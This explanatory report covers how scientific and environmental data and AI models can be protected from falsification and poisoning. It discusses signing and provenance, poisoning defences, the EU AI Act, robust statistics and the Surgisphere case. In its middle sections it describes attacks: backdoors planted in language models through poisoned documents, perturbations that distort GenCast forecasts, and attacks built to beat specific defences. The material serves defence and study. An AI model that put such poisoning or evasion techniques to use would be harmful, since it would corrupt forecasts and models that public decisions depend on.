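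Anyone can write a false PROV record, just as the Chinese monitoring firms kept complete files on samples they had swapped. A signature would show who wrote the record, but to check whether it is true, another team has to run the same program on the same input and compare the results. The hashes will match only if the outputs are identical to the last bit, and large calculations often give slightly different outputs on different computers. Few teams have the resources to repeat a whole reanalysis.

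C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, has developed content credentials for images. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement that contains a hash of the image and information about its origin or edits. Editing software can add a new statement that refers to the previous one, so a user can follow the image's history. But anyone can strip the credentials from a file, so their absence is suspicious only if the archive that supplied the image attaches them to everything it publishes.

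Developers can sign model files in a similar way, by hashing every file in the model and signing the list of hashes. A user who downloads the model can then detect whether the host has replaced the model's parameters. The signature does not protect against a backdoor from poisoned training data, because a developer who doesn't know about the poisoning would still sign the model.

### Satellite archives are ahead of weather networks

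The best example of these tools in a scientific archive comes from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) piloted a blockchain, a shared form of append-only log, to verify the integrity, time and provenance of satellite data throughout the supply chain (ESA, *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain*, 2020).

ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service ICD* (2024) describes Copernicus's central Traceability Service. When a data producer creates a satellite product, it registers a signed record containing the product's hash. Archives add records when they copy or delete the product, and a final record marks it as obsolete. Anyone can check a file against these records without an account, but only authorised users can add them. The records can also include hashes for parts of a product, so someone who downloads one wavelength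 band can check it without the whole package.

The records can list the inputs a producer used to make each product. ESA explains that if a calibration file turns out to be faulty, users can then find the products that depend on it. The service does not track what users do with the data, so it cannot identify models trained on a faulty product. It also starts only when the product is created, so if an attacker had already fed data showing false fires into a ground station, the resulting file would still get a valid record.

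The signatures make altered records detectable, but users still depend on the central registry to include every record. A public log with outside copies would better protect against omissions. It is also unclear how much of the archive the service covers. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2025) reported nearly 80 petabytes of data online and more than 34 million new products from the Sentinel satellites in 2024, but in its document, ESA promises checks only for products that have records.

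Weather services exchange data with much weaker protection. Under the World Meteorological Organization's current system, WIS2, a service announces new data in a short message with a download link. WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message Encoding* (2024) recommends but does not require including a hash, which it says is for detecting corruption during download. The format has no field for a signature, so an attacker who can change both the file and the message can calculate a new hash. The links may use HTTP or FTP, which are unencrypted, and the document states that "No security considerations have been made for this standard."

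That sentence applies to the message format, and the computers and connections that carry the messages may have their own protections. Some services use the optional hash. For example, NWP SAF's *wis2 notification*, a script for distributing satellite data, calculates one with SHA-512.

Signatures are generally small enough to include in WMO messages, which can be up to 8,192 bytes. An Ed25519 signature written as text takes 88 bytes. ML-DSA, a standard designed to withstand future quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes, or 3,228 as text, which is about 40% of the maximum message size. These larger signatures would still fit in most cases, and they make sense for a climate archive that people will rely on for decades.

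### Why a second measurement is necessary, and what it costs

Checking whether a signed temperature reading is accurate requires a second measurement. The second measurement helps only if the same fault or attacker is unlikely to affect both. Another thermometer in the same shelter would reveal a broken sensor, but not someone heating both thermometers with a hairdryer. A thermometer at another site, with a different owner, would reveal either problem.

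The cost depends on whether the measurement can wait. A regulator can return to a polluted field and take another soil sample. Suppose it retests a random share *p* of a laboratory's samples, and each retest of a false sample exposes the fraud. If the laboratory has falsified *k* samples, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the regulator pays to retest 5% of samples, a laboratory that falsifies 50 results has a 92% chance of being caught, and one that falsifies five has a 23% chance. Retesting at this rate is good value against routine fraud but gives poor protection against a single important false result.

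Nobody can measure yesterday's air temperature today, so a second instrument can verify a weather station's readings only if it was already running at the time. That instrument needs its own site, power, maintenance and calibration, so checking one station this way can cost nearly as much as building another. Existing nearby stations and satellites provide some checks for free, but they measure a slightly different place or quantity and can therefore miss small falsifications.

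### Advice from security agencies

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published advice on these problems, *AI Data Security*, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to data, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. The original data should have a signature, and whoever changes it later should sign the new version. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the data.

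Hashes also help with data from the web, where some image collections are only lists of links. When a linked website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The NSA estimates that an effective attack on one such collection, COYO-700M, could cost as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list stored a hash of each image, a developer can discard every image that has changed.

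Hashes don't protect against someone who adds false text to Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the snapshot already contains that text when the hash is calculated. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends taking the snapshots in random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

When web data has no trusted curator, the NSA suggests accepting only information that appears on many sites. This would make an attack more expensive, but it is a poor test for measurements because many sites can repeat the same false reading.

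The NSA's rule for telling attacks from natural drift is also doubtful. The NSA considers gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. But abrupt changes can be innocent, as the pressure jump at Bergen was. So is a switch from miles to kilometres, which the NSA itself lists as an example of drift. An attacker who has read the advice can also make changes gradually.

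CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the advice. This includes NOAA, a federal agency, but not university laboratories unless they belong to one of these groups. Neither the advice nor the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition dates from March 2025, creates a legal duty.

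Hershkovitz argues that agencies should require provenance and integrity controls when people create datasets and models, instead of waiting until deployment. This is sound advice for scientific data, because a signature added late can only preserve any false values already in the data.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers the data developers use to train, validate and test these systems. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable practices for the origin and collection of data, for cleaning and labelling, and for assumptions about what the data measure. The datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article does not require hashes or signatures.

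Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the system itself. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts*, high-risk systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err. A false satellite observation in a running system would come under Article 15, since Article 10 covers only the data used in development.

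The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act fits hacking by an outsider better than it fits a factory falsifying its own emissions figures. The factory may be authorised to supply those figures, and it doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to falsify them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems and shortcomings in the article more generally in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

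These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that control access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one.

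The standard for Article 10 may make the duty on data poisoning more specific. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* shows that a June 2025 draft had a clause on poisoned data that referred readers to the work on cybersecurity.

Whether a scientific system will count as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure*.

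| Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Modelling wildfire spread or finding flood-prone areas, with no link to dispatch | No |
| Interpreting wildfire or flood risk to help place crews in advance, with a commander confirming the decision | No, exempt as preparatory work |
| Predicting a wildfire and dispatching crews or recommending where to send them | Yes |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
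| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Using live water levels to manage locks and protect road traffic | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |

This classification is still provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

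On this reading, the high-risk rules would not apply to a general weather model, even if its forecast fed a wildfire system that they did cover. The developer of the wildfire system would have to document its training data and protect the system against manipulation, but would have no control over the satellite operator or the weather archive. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so none of these rules would apply to a purpose-built research model, even if it was trained on a forged dataset. A medical model could come under the 2028 date if its maker sells it as a medical device.

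### Volunteers and poorly funded stations

Strict provenance rules could exclude data that science needs. The NSA advises organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible. A volunteer with a garden weather station is unlikely to qualify. A poor country's weather service may lack the staff to manage keys and certificates, even though much of the software is free.

Rejecting genuine but unsigned readings would do the most harm where stations are scarce. Suppose a thermometer has a typical error of 2 °C. If the short-range forecast for its location has a typical error of 1 °C, combining the two reduces the error only slightly, to about 0.9 °C. In a remote region where the forecast error is 3 °C, the same thermometer reduces it to about 1.7 °C.

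Part of the objection comes from confusing authentication with encryption. Encryption would stop amateurs from reading radiosonde messages, which they use to track and recover fallen instruments. Vaisala prefers authentication codes partly because they leave the messages readable. Signatures would likewise let scientists check the data they receive over open satellite links with their own dishes, while keeping those links open.

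Larger organisations can also take over some of the work. Copernicus supplies the certificates that data producers need for its Traceability Service, and a weather service could do the same for small stations. A station can build up a record of reliability without revealing its owner's name, because its key only has to show that this month's readings come from the same source as last month's.

Archives could still accept unsigned readings but limit their influence, since an attacker could otherwise just leave out the signature. New keys would also have to start with little weight, because an attacker could create a thousand of them and pose as a thousand volunteers. A key would gain weight only after its readings had agreed with established stations for some time. An attacker could still wait for a key to gain weight, and an honest newcomer with no stations nearby would have no readings to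 match, so a forecasting centre might have to install a trusted instrument there.

Excluding volunteers would also remove some of the independent measurements that signatures cannot replace. Members of a French climate association flagged the suspicious temperatures at the Paris airport. A rule that admitted only signed data from official stations would have let in the suspect readings and excluded those from the amateurs' thermometers nearby.

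## Models and statistics that tolerate corrupted data

Some false records will go undetected even when data are signed and checked against a second measurement. Modellers can limit the damage by choosing methods whose results change little when part of the data is wrong, though most of these methods are somewhat less accurate than standard ones when the data are sound.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this tolerance with the breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be corrupted by any amount without making the result arbitrarily wrong. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single false value can shift it by any amount. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, so trimming 10% at each end gives a breakdown point of 10%. The median, or middle value, has a breakdown point of 50%. No method can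 do better in general, because when most of the data are false, the true values can't be identified from the data alone.

Suppose an air monitor reports ten daily particle levels: 20, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 30 and 35. A misplaced decimal point then multiplies the highest value, or the two highest, by ten.

| | Correct data | One value wrong | Two values wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.0 | 57.5 | 84.5 |
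| Trimmed mean (10% at each end) | 25.6 | 25.6 | 59.4 |
| Median | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

With clean, normally distributed data, the median's random error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so it needs about 57% more readings to match the mean's precision. A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee an accurate result. If officials report falsely low values on 40% of days, the median of all the reports can be as low as the 17th percentile of the honest ones.

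### A trend that survives two false values

The Theil–Sen method estimates a trend by drawing a line through every pair of points and taking the median of the slopes. Clare (2023), in *Robust linear forecasting of trends in water quality*, recommends it because least squares handles outliers badly. *Nonparametric Estimate of Trend*, a help page from the US national laboratory PNNL, places the trend line through the median time and the median value.

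The ten yearly values that rise from 0 to 1.8 form 45 pairs, each with a slope of 0.2. Changing two values affects 17 of these pairs and leaves 28 unchanged. The median is the 23rd slope in order of size, so it is still 0.2, whatever the two false values are. One false value was enough to erase the trend with least squares.

Three false values affect 24 pairs, which is a majority. An attacker can raise the first value from 0 to 1.4 and lower the last two, 1.6 and 1.8, to 0.2. All 24 affected slopes are then zero or negative, and the Theil–Sen slope is zero. The three false values lie within the original range, so a range check would not find them. In a longer record where a share *e* of the values is false, about (1 − *e*)² of the pairs are unaffected. This stays above half as long as *e* is below 29.3%, the breakdown point that Clare gives.

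The breakdown point measures how many false records an estimate can tolerate, so a high one offers little protection against small changes to many records. Raising the first five values by 0.66 and lowering the last five by the same amount erases the least-squares trend and cuts the Theil–Sen slope from 0.2 to 0.035. A sensor that drifts steadily for ten years would bias both estimates equally.

### Filtering out suspect records

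Developers can also delete suspicious records before training, and Mohus and colleagues list several ways to find them. One method, "reject on negative impact", removes training records that reduce a classifier's accuracy. Others measure how far a record lies from the rest, or look for records that produce unusual activity inside a trained network.

A crude filter can miss the outliers it is meant to catch. In the air monitor example, the false value of 350 is only 2.84 standard deviations above the mean, so a filter that deletes anything beyond three standard deviations keeps it. No value among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, because a huge value also inflates the standard deviation. Measuring distances from the median solves this problem. The typical reading is 2.5 from the median, and the false one is 130 times as far.

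The main weakness of filtering in environmental science is that genuine extremes look like outliers too. In the 1980s, software flagged some of the first very low satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as suspect, but they were real measurements of the ozone hole. Similarly, a filter that deletes the top 1% of daily rainfall values over ten years removes about 36 of 3,650 days. These probably include the wettest day of nearly every year, so a flood model trained on the rest would have no examples of the events that are most important to predict. The knowledge-graph filter for medical answers makes a similar mistake when it flags a new treatment.

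Keeping a flagged extreme value is safer unless independent evidence contradicts it. A real storm usually appears on radar, at neighbouring gauges and later in river levels, so a forger would have to falsify all of these records. But a short, very local cloudburst may register at only one gauge.

Filtering out subtler poison requires much more information about the clean data. Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the information a simple detector would need to find them: the number of records, the distribution of each variable, or the relationship between each pair. If an attacker changes only relationships among three variables, a detector for a table of 100 variables would have to check 161,700 triples against the expected relationship for each.

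### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the corrupted records. It gives a robustness certificate, a proof that a particular prediction cannot change while the number of corrupted records stays below a stated limit.

The developer divides the training data into *k* separate parts, using a hash of each record to decide where it goes. The developer then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Inserting or deleting a record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so *m* such changes cannot alter the result if

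*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. With 38 votes to 12 among 50 models, twelve inserted or deleted records can at worst make the vote 26 to 24. A thirteenth could produce a tie.

Altering a record can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version has a different hash and may go to a different part, where it affects a second model. The same 38–12 vote therefore guarantees safety against only six altered records. If the attacker can change only the labels, the developer can assign records by their inputs alone, so that each false label affects only one vote.

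Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
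| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models allows a larger lead, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes. On the photographs, 50 models reached 70.2% accuracy, whereas one network of the same type trained on all the images would get about 90% right. The lower accuracy comes with a certificate that covers changes to 0.018% of the training data.

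*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. But guaranteeing safety against the 250 documents that created a backdoor in language models would take a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. Models trained on so little text would write poorly.

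The later paper *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates somewhat by using each part of the data to train several models. Room for further improvement may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

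Scientific data need to be divided by source instead of by individual record. One tampered weather station can supply thousands of false readings, and hashing each reading would scatter them across all 50 parts. Assigning all of a station's readings to the same part would limit the damage to one model per tampered station. This doesn't help if the same fault affects every station.

Numerical predictions need a median instead of a vote. If 50 models each predict tomorrow's temperature, 12 corrupted models cannot push the median below the 13th-lowest or above the 38th-lowest of the original predictions. This limit is more useful when the 50 models agree closely. Levine and Feizi tested only image classifiers, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much the method worsens the performance of a climate or pollution model.

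### Randomised smoothing

Voting can also protect a finished model against altered inputs. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of the same input, each with different random noise added, and the most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that an attacker cannot change the winning label without moving the input by at least

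*R* = *σ*/2 · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The distance *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

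The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Moving the input by a distance *d* can lower *p*_A to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. At *d* = 0.64 this bound is 0.5, where another label could be equally likely. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it applies to a neural network of any size.

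A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, it shifts each value by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. The attack on maps of land-cover change could shift each value by 2 steps, a distance of 3.0 on an image of this size. Smoothing with more noise extends the radius but obscures the image. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy on clean images fell to 44%. The same kind of network without smoothing usually labels about 76% of clean images correctly.

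Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each image, using 100,000 noisy copies and accepting a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Getting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and 100 copies.

Part of the loss in accuracy occurs because an ordinary model has not been trained on such noisy inputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason, and that training on noisy examples helps.

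Researchers have used smoothing with at least one scientific instrument. The thesis *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies it to a model that identifies 12 volatile organic compounds from the light they absorb. The network has only 18,246 parameters, so running it 100,000 times takes little compute.

### From one label to a whole forecast

A forecast is a number or a map of numbers, so a guarantee has to say how far it can move. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify a single number by averaging the model's predictions over noisy inputs. If *C* is the variance of those predictions, the average cannot move by more than *ε* while the input moves by less than

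*R* = *σ* √(ln(1 + *ε*²/*C*)).

For a temperature forecast with *σ* = 0.5, a variance of 1 and a tolerance of 2 °C, the radius *R* is 0.63. Zhang and Frank get larger radii by also measuring how steeply the average changes near the input. They tested this on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, a much simpler task than forecasting weather.

Another option is to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question. *TrajRS* (2026) does this for pedestrians' paths, where the question is whether the prediction error stays below a safety limit. The answer depends on the path the pedestrian actually took, so this certificate is useful for testing a model on past cases but cannot be computed for a live forecast.

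Certifying every value on a weather map separately produces many wrong certificates. With a 0.1% chance of failure at each of GenCast's 65,160 grid points, about 65 certificates for a single variable would be wrong. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) describe the same build-up of uncertainty in image maps and certify the whole output instead. Their method runs the model on many noisy inputs, picks the output closest to the majority, and limits how far the result can move. Because it picks one of the outputs, it wouldn't blur a storm as averaging would.

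But a limit on the average change across the whole map allows large local errors. If the root-mean-square change over 65,160 points is 0.1 °C, the temperature at one point could still change by 25 °C. The attacks on GenCast targeted individual cities, where this kind of guarantee is weakest.

A forecasting centre could instead certify the answer to one important question, such as whether London will have a gale. GenCast's two input states contain more than 10 million values, so the attack's tiny changes add up to a large distance. At the attack's limit of 0.25% of the background error per value, the distance is about 7.9 background errors. With *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the smoothing noise would have to be about six times the background error, which would probably ruin the forecast. For the 0.08% change that produced extreme wind on average, the noise would have to be about twice the background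 error, which is less certain to ruin it. With 100,000 copies, certifying one two-day forecast would still take 16 million runs of the network.

Smoothing can reduce errors in practice without providing a certificate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged 20 noisy predictions of where a car would go. On data from German roundabouts, an attack raised one model's average error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. Training and running the model with smoothing reduced the error under attack to 0.487 metres, but more than tripled the error on clean data, to 0.376 metres. A second model improved slightly on both attacked and clean data. One badly chosen noise setting more than doubled the first model's error under attack, to 10.6 metres. No comparable measurements seem to exist for weather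 or climate models.

### Adversarial training, physical laws and ensembles

In adversarial training, the developer trains on altered inputs and looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average of

max *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over all changes *δ* within the attack budget.

At every step, the training algorithm attacks the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters to resist that attack. If each attack takes ten rounds, this requires roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

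Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, and the reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Large weights give an attacker more influence over the output, so the training shrinks them, but this also makes the model respond less to real differences. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites proofs that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy limits the accuracy any algorithm can achieve in linear models. It also cites evidence that additional unlabelled data can improve robustness, which may help with satellite images, most of which are unlabelled.

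Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training of weather models to require too much computation or to make forecasts worse. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and there seem to be no published trials on a large weather model.

Physical constraints are an easy way to prevent some impossible outputs. The laser spectroscopy thesis includes a model that estimates the gases in a mixture during combustion. Adding rules for carbon balance, steady trends and maximum yields made the model's concentration curves smoother and more physically realistic. The thesis describes this as a way to improve the solutions, not as a defence against attack, and a forger could satisfy such rules. For example, ethane and ethylene both contain two carbon atoms per molecule, so reporting one as the other leaves the carbon balance intact. A weather map with 5 million values has even more room for error.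 A rule that fixes the total mass of the atmosphere removes only one of 5 million ways to change the map, so a map with a false storm can easily satisfy it.

Combining models helps less when they share mistakes, and a simple formula shows how much less. If *m* models have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the error by

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*).

Averaging five equally accurate models with unrelated errors reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error to 45% of a single model's, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 92%. Attacks on satellite images often transferred between models, so errors may be highly correlated under attack. An attacker who knows all the models can also target their average directly. There seem to be no measurements of how well ensembles defend scientific models, although weather services already run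 ensembles for other reasons.

Using a larger model does not reliably reduce the effect of corrupted data either. Li and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of each of two satellite-image models under ordinary image damage. The larger versions lost less accuracy when classifying whole scenes (5.1 and 5.6 percentage points, against 7.9 and 8.3 for the smaller versions) but more when labelling individual pixels.

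### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to beat it. According to Cohen and colleagues, stronger attackers later broke many of the defences researchers had proposed without proof. In the ten-year trend, the best two-value attack on least squares leaves the Theil–Sen slope at 0.2. A researcher who tried only that attack would conclude that Theil–Sen was safe, even though the three-value attack designed for it erases the trend.

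Some defences appear to work because they block the usual attacks, which rely on the model's gradient. Suppose a weather model rounds every input temperature to the nearest degree. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. An informed attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then changes chosen values just enough to cross a rounding threshold, and the rounding enlarges each change to a full degree.

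A fair test gives the attacker a full description of the defence and enough time to design an attack against it. If the defence is a filter, the attacker should search only among false records that the filter accepts. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker should look for changes that work on average over many random draws of the noise. Testers should also include genuine extremes, because a filter that stops every attack but also deletes every real storm is useless. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers of weather models routinely test them against attacks such as theirs. A defence that passes such a test may still fail against a different attacker.

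Certificates avoid this problem because they hold for every attacker who stays within the stated limits, including one who knows the defence. However, those limits are narrow. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive changes to the input. Shifting a satellite image by a few pixels can exceed the certified distance even though the picture looks the same. A certificate also applies to whatever answer the model gives, so a model trained on falsified pollution readings can receive a valid certificate for a wrong prediction.

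An attacker may also be able to make a certified system return no label, rather than a wrong one. The method of Cohen and colleagues does this when the vote among noisy copies is too close, and they warn that an attacker can make this happen often with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. This would be a nuisance for a photo library, but a flood-warning system needs a plan for when the model returns no label.

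## How false data has affected public decisions

False data affects the public when it changes a decision, such as whether to close a road during a flood or stop a drug trial. Most errors have no such effect because the correct number would have led to the same decision.

### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

Forecasters and economists describe these choices with the cost-loss rule. Suppose a city can pay *C* to protect itself against a flood that would otherwise cause a loss of *L*. If the probability of the flood is *p* and protection prevents the whole loss, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The city should therefore pay for protection when

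*p* > *C*/*L*.

If protection costs 2 million and the flood would cost 10 million, the threshold for acting is a flood probability of 0.20. With a correct forecast of 0.30, the city pays the 2 million. If someone alters the data so that the forecast falls to 0.15, the city does nothing and faces an expected loss of 0.30 × 10 million = 3 million, which is 1 million more than the cost of protection. The table shows other changes to the forecast for the same city.

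| Correct forecast | False forecast | Effect on the decision | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 | None | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | The city skips protection | 1.0 million |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | The city skips protection | 0.1 million |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | The city protects itself needlessly | 1.0 million |

A small change in a forecast probability affects a decision only near the threshold for acting, where a single mistake does little harm because the two choices are almost equally good. In general, changing the probability by *d* cannot raise the expected loss from one decision by more than *dL*, where *L* is the potential loss. An attacker who can move a forecast only slightly can therefore do serious harm only when the potential loss is very large or the attack affects a great many decisions.

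One false forecast can change many decisions when they all depend on a fixed public threshold. Suppose 1,000 farms use the same flood forecast, and each acts when the probability of a flood exceeds its ratio of cost to loss. If those ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, falsely lowering the forecast from 0.30 to 0.15 changes the decision on about 150 farms. If the government instead orders every farm to act whenever the forecast exceeds 0.20, the same false forecast changes the decision on all 1,000. Official thresholds are also widely known, as the "blue-sky" limit was when Chinese cities reported so many days just inside it. The simulated attack that removed a cyclone's rain from a GenCast forecast would have brought the probability below almost any threshold.

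If false data leads a city to skip flood protection because the forecast probability is 0.15 when the true probability is 0.30, the mistake is hard to recognise afterwards. Seven times out of ten there is no flood and the city has saved 2 million, so nobody is likely to investigate. A flood wouldn't prove that the forecast was false either, since floods should follow about one in seven correct forecasts of 0.15. To show that false data changed policy, researchers need a record of what the decision-makers relied on or a comparison of many decisions.

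### The Surgisphere papers

One documented case is a decision that the World Health Organization (WHO) made in 2020. Surgisphere, a Chicago company run by the vascular surgeon Sapan Desai, supplied patient data for two papers on Covid-19. The New England Journal of Medicine published one on heart disease on 1 May, and The Lancet published one on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on 22 May, according to The Hospitalist. The Lancet paper covered about 96,000 hospital patients, about 14,000 of whom had received hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. It reported that the treated patients were more likely to die and to develop abnormal heart rhythms.

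WHO was then running Solidarity, a trial that randomly assigned patients to standard care or to one of four treatments, including hydroxychloroquine.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | The Lancet publishes the hydroxychloroquine paper |
| 23 May | Solidarity's executive group pauses the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial |
| 25 May | WHO announces the pause |
| 3 June | WHO announces that this part will resume |
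| 4 June | Both journals announce retractions |
| 17 June | WHO ends this part because the drug does not reduce deaths |

Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, explained the pause at a press conference transcribed in Rev's *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference May 25* (2020). She said that the paper had led to questions from Solidarity's own investigators and that regulators in many countries were discussing the data. The trial's leaders decided to "err on the side of caution". Four days later, a WHO spokesman attributed the pause to the study "and other factors", according to *Bi-weekly press briefing 29 May 2020* (2020), a summary from the United Nations office in Geneva (UNOG). The paper was not the only cause, but the decision came one day after it appeared, and the other factors Swaminathan named were mostly reactions to it.

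The executive group could not compare the paper with Solidarity's own results. Trial leaders normally don't see results while a trial is running, so that they cannot influence it, and only a separate safety board had access. Swaminathan also warned at the briefing that observational studies, which follow patients whose doctors chose the treatment, can be biased however large they are. Her objection to the method was sound, but it did not address the real problem, which was whether the patients existed. Statisticians assume that they do even when adjusting for the possibility that sicker patients received the drug.

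Mahase reports in *Covid-19*, a BMJ news article, that 146 outside researchers questioned the study's methods and the integrity of its data. Desai's three co-authors, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, then arranged an independent review. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020), they explain that Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, saying that this would break confidentiality agreements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three co-authors could no longer vouch for the data.

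The other paper had the same weakness. In *Retraction*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) told the New England Journal of Medicine that they were withdrawing it because they had lacked access to the raw data and no outside auditor could obtain it. The two notices establish that leading journals had published figures that nobody outside the company could check, and that one set of figures had helped to stop part of an international trial. They do not establish that anyone invented records.

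WHO ended the pause after 11 days, before the retractions. The safety board had examined deaths among Solidarity's own patients and found no reason to change the trial, according to Rev's *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference June 3* (2020). WHO could reverse its decision without proof that Surgisphere's data were unsound because the company could not have influenced the trial's data.

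The pause probably did no harm to the patients it kept out of the hydroxychloroquine group, because the drug turned out not to work. Solidarity had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients in a little over two months, or roughly 50 a day. If they were divided evenly among the four treatments and standard care, the pause kept about 100 patients out of that group. Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Paper* reports that in the British RECOVERY trial, 25.7% of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 on standard treatment. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the result is poor evidence that the drug was harmful, though it is good evidence against any substantial benefit. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): Solidarity Trial and hydroxychloroquine* (2020) cites both trials and a review of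 other evidence as the basis for ending this part of Solidarity.

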